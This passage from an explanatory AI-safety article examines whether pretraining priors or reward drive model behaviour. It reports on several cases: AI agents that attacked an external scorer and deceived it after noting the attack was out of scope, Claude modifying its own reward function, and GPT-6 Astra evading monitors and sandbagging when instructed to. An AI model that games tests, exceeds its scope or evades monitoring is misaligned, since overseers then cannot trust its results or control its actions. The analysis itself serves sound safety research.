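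Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for the analysis.

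The agents' behaviour resembles a step of the classic theory in which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a capable agent would run experiments to find out what determines its reward. These agents ran such experiments on their scorer, and some gave up their own chance of passing to do so.

However, an evaluation score only records how the model did, whereas a reward signal changes the model's weights during training. The agents may have tried to pass because training had rewarded passing, because they thought passing was their assignment, or because people in their training text try to pass tests. The transcripts could look much the same in each case.

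An agent that cared only about its own score would also have little reason to sacrifice its run for others. Some volunteers had little to lose because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but others accepted a real risk. They may have learned this behavior from human text, in which people often help their peers, or from later training. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases.

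The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering. Pretraining, or perhaps later safety training, had enabled the agents to raise these objections, but the objections rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

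The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained the research model. METR has called for investigations that go further and, according to The Decoder, wants them to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. If investigators could also test the model from before those runs, they could begin to separate the effects of the prior and the reward.

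### Gaming a test or pursuing reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that people use "reward hacking" for two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring output, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the numerical reward for its own sake. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but does not thereby become the trained system's goal. He thinks nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming. As evidence against reward optimization, he cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

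Turner predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time across varied settings.
2. It learned this from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
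3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The Hugging Face agents came closest to the third condition, since they tried to deceive the process they thought assigned their scores. They did not meet the first, because many had impossible tasks, so they never had to choose between completing the task and passing. Nobody has published enough about their training to judge whether they met the second.

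Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments because of pretraining. He had argued that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, so reward-seeking cannot become its main goal. Language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, and they may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue it. He therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though still unlikely to arise on its own. On this account, the prior could supply the goal that classic theory expects in an agent trained from scratch.

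He also predicts that no such result would recur in a model that has never read about AI. Testing this would come closer to isolating the prior than any evidence from frontier models does, because it would compare similar training from two different starting points.

The reason an agent tampers with tests affects the remedy, though critics reply that the distinction matters little in practice because an agent that tampers to "solve the task" does the same damage as one that wants reward. If a model pursues reward itself, securing the grader against tampering becomes the priority, and the model might behave unpredictably once it no longer receives reward. If it has learned to make its work look successful, developers need to change which kinds of success they reward.

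Turner acknowledges that researchers cannot reliably tell why an AI took a particular action. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "higher reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating an idea from pretraining, or pursuing some other goal that reward would help it reach.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A base model's reasoning begins as an imitation of human explanations, so this might suggest that reinforcement learning has eroded the prior.

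OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. But the results come mostly from tests with such instructions, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. The findings don't establish that Astra's reasoning has moved away from human writing, since people also leave out incriminating details.

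The model's design may also play a part. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Such a model could reveal less in its written reasoning even if reinforcement learning had not changed the style of that reasoning. The experts in the article worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, not necessarily that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide monitoring standard.

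OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The company credits changes ranging from what the pretraining data contained to how reinforcement learning was graded. Because these changes affected both the prior and the reward, the improvement cannot be attributed to either one alone.

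In June, METR had given a reason to be cautious about this kind of improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might become more concerned if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. Astra has fewer flags, and its reasoning is less revealing. We would expect this from a better-behaved model, but also from one that is better at avoiding flags.

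### Does human text supply a model's values?

The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty suggests an optimistic view of frontier models. On this view, web text already reflects much of what people know and value, so pretraining produces most of the desired behaviour and the reward only has to adjust it. Learning the adjustment should be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, and a developer who knows that the reward model makes mistakes has reason to give the prior some weight.

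Opponents consider closeness to web text a stopgap, because developers can reward the qualities they want directly. They argue that a model acting in the world should pick the best action, even if people would rarely pick it. Defenders of the prior respond that people may never be able to give good feedback on some complex questions, such as whether an AI is telling the truth about something they can't check. They argue that a model that moves far from human text would then learn to exploit mistakes in that feedback. The dispute depends largely on how good human feedback can become.

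The Hugging Face incident counts against the strongest version of the optimistic view. Hundreds of agents had impossible tasks and a shared message board, a situation that human text hardly covers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that a limited KL budget gives weak protection in unfamiliar situations. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained these agents with a KL penalty, so the incident does not test the penalty itself.

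A more sceptical view is that the penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly constrains plans. A model could write pages of fluent reasoning that lead to an exploit. Suppose the exploit depends on five steps in the reasoning, such as "the task looks impossible" or "other agents are already doing this", and the base model would take each step one time in four. No single step would look strange, but the base model would take all five only about one time in 1,000. With β = 0.05, a model that always took all five would incur a penalty of 0.35 points, less than the one point it would earn for a pass.

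This view is too strong if taken literally, because the total divergence does include unlikely plans. If the base model would take each turn only one time in 10,000, the same five turns would add up to 46 nats and incur a penalty of 2.3 points. The penalty can deter a plan whose every step is very unlikely under the base model, but it has much less effect on a plan that people could persuade themselves to follow.

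Even without a KL penalty, a model is unlikely to adopt a drastic strategy unless something similar has earned reward before, because modern training makes small updates based on what the model has already tried. If training has rewarded it for leading someone out of a burning building, it will probably not blow up the building to get them out faster. This argument applies well to strategies that seem extreme at every step, but less well when an ordinary-looking action has extreme consequences. For example, an agent may have used a stored password in thousands of harmless tasks before it uses one that belongs to someone else.

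### Will more reinforcement learning wear the prior away?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, see reliance on human data as a limit to overcome. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI what humans already know "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself (Physics World). The Decoder traces the idea to Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", in which he argued that methods with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computation eventually beat those based on human intuition. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round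 (*Learning from experience*, 2026).

Games provide the best support for their case. Silver's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and surpassed the strongest earlier programs. But the designers wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning, so the proxy reward was the same as the true reward, and there was no faulty reward for human examples to protect against. Few tasks outside games have a reward like that. Learning from experience alone can also be extremely slow, as the random Minecraft player shows, although an agent that learns *mostly* from experience could still start from a pretrained model.

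Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he strongly disputes the idea that researchers already know in outline how to make such agents care about people. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument to language models. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

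Byrnes thinks an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about particular outcomes. He calls the second method *consequentialism*. A system that selects actions only by their results will lie or cause harm whenever that works, unless its designers find a way to prevent it. He believes that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation in pretraining, and that they are mostly not ruthless because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless.

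He expects this protection to disappear as AI goes beyond what people know. His example is millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, in the hope that they invent new sciences. The models would need a rule for deciding which new ideas to keep, and he argues that the rule would have to depend on results. Each update to their weights would then add learning from results and dilute the influence of pretraining, until almost none was left. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he also expects reward specification failures to become a major problem again, because designers write reward functions in code rather than natural language.

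Byrnes does not think a KL penalty would solve this. He expects a penalty that limits only how much the model changes at each training step to stop working once the model has drifted too far for small corrections to bring it back. Measuring the penalty from the original base model would keep the reference fixed, but it could prevent the model from learning anything very new. Suppose a report in a newly invented science averages 0.05 nats per token of divergence from the original model. A 10,000-token report would then diverge by 500 nats and, at β = 0.05, incur a penalty of 25 points. Developers would have to weaken the penalty or reset the reference model, and the original model would then constrain training less.

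The 2026 evidence doesn't show whether reinforcement learning is already weakening the prior. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the models METR had tested earlier, as Byrnes's argument might suggest, but OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaves less. How much reinforcement learning each model received is unpublished. Byrnes's main prediction is also about systems that learn for long periods without human input, which the tested models don't do.

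Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* challenged its argument. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older papers that credit pretraining with most of a model's abilities may no longer apply. Others doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only options. For example, people learn from surprising observations and pursue goals they chose to fit their existing values. They often notice when success at a goal conflicts with those values, which limits how ruthless they become.

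One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that *character training*, which teaches a model to act according to a written description of good character, could preserve a language model's good behaviour if developers repeated it as the model learned. Byrnes replied that the method depends on pretraining. In human text, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest writing, so a model trained to follow such a promise becomes more honest. If everyone online lied immediately after promising honesty, the same training would produce a liar. He therefore sees less reason to expect character training to work as a model moves further from human text. Researchers could test this by giving existing models increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and measuring whether the same character training has less effect each time.
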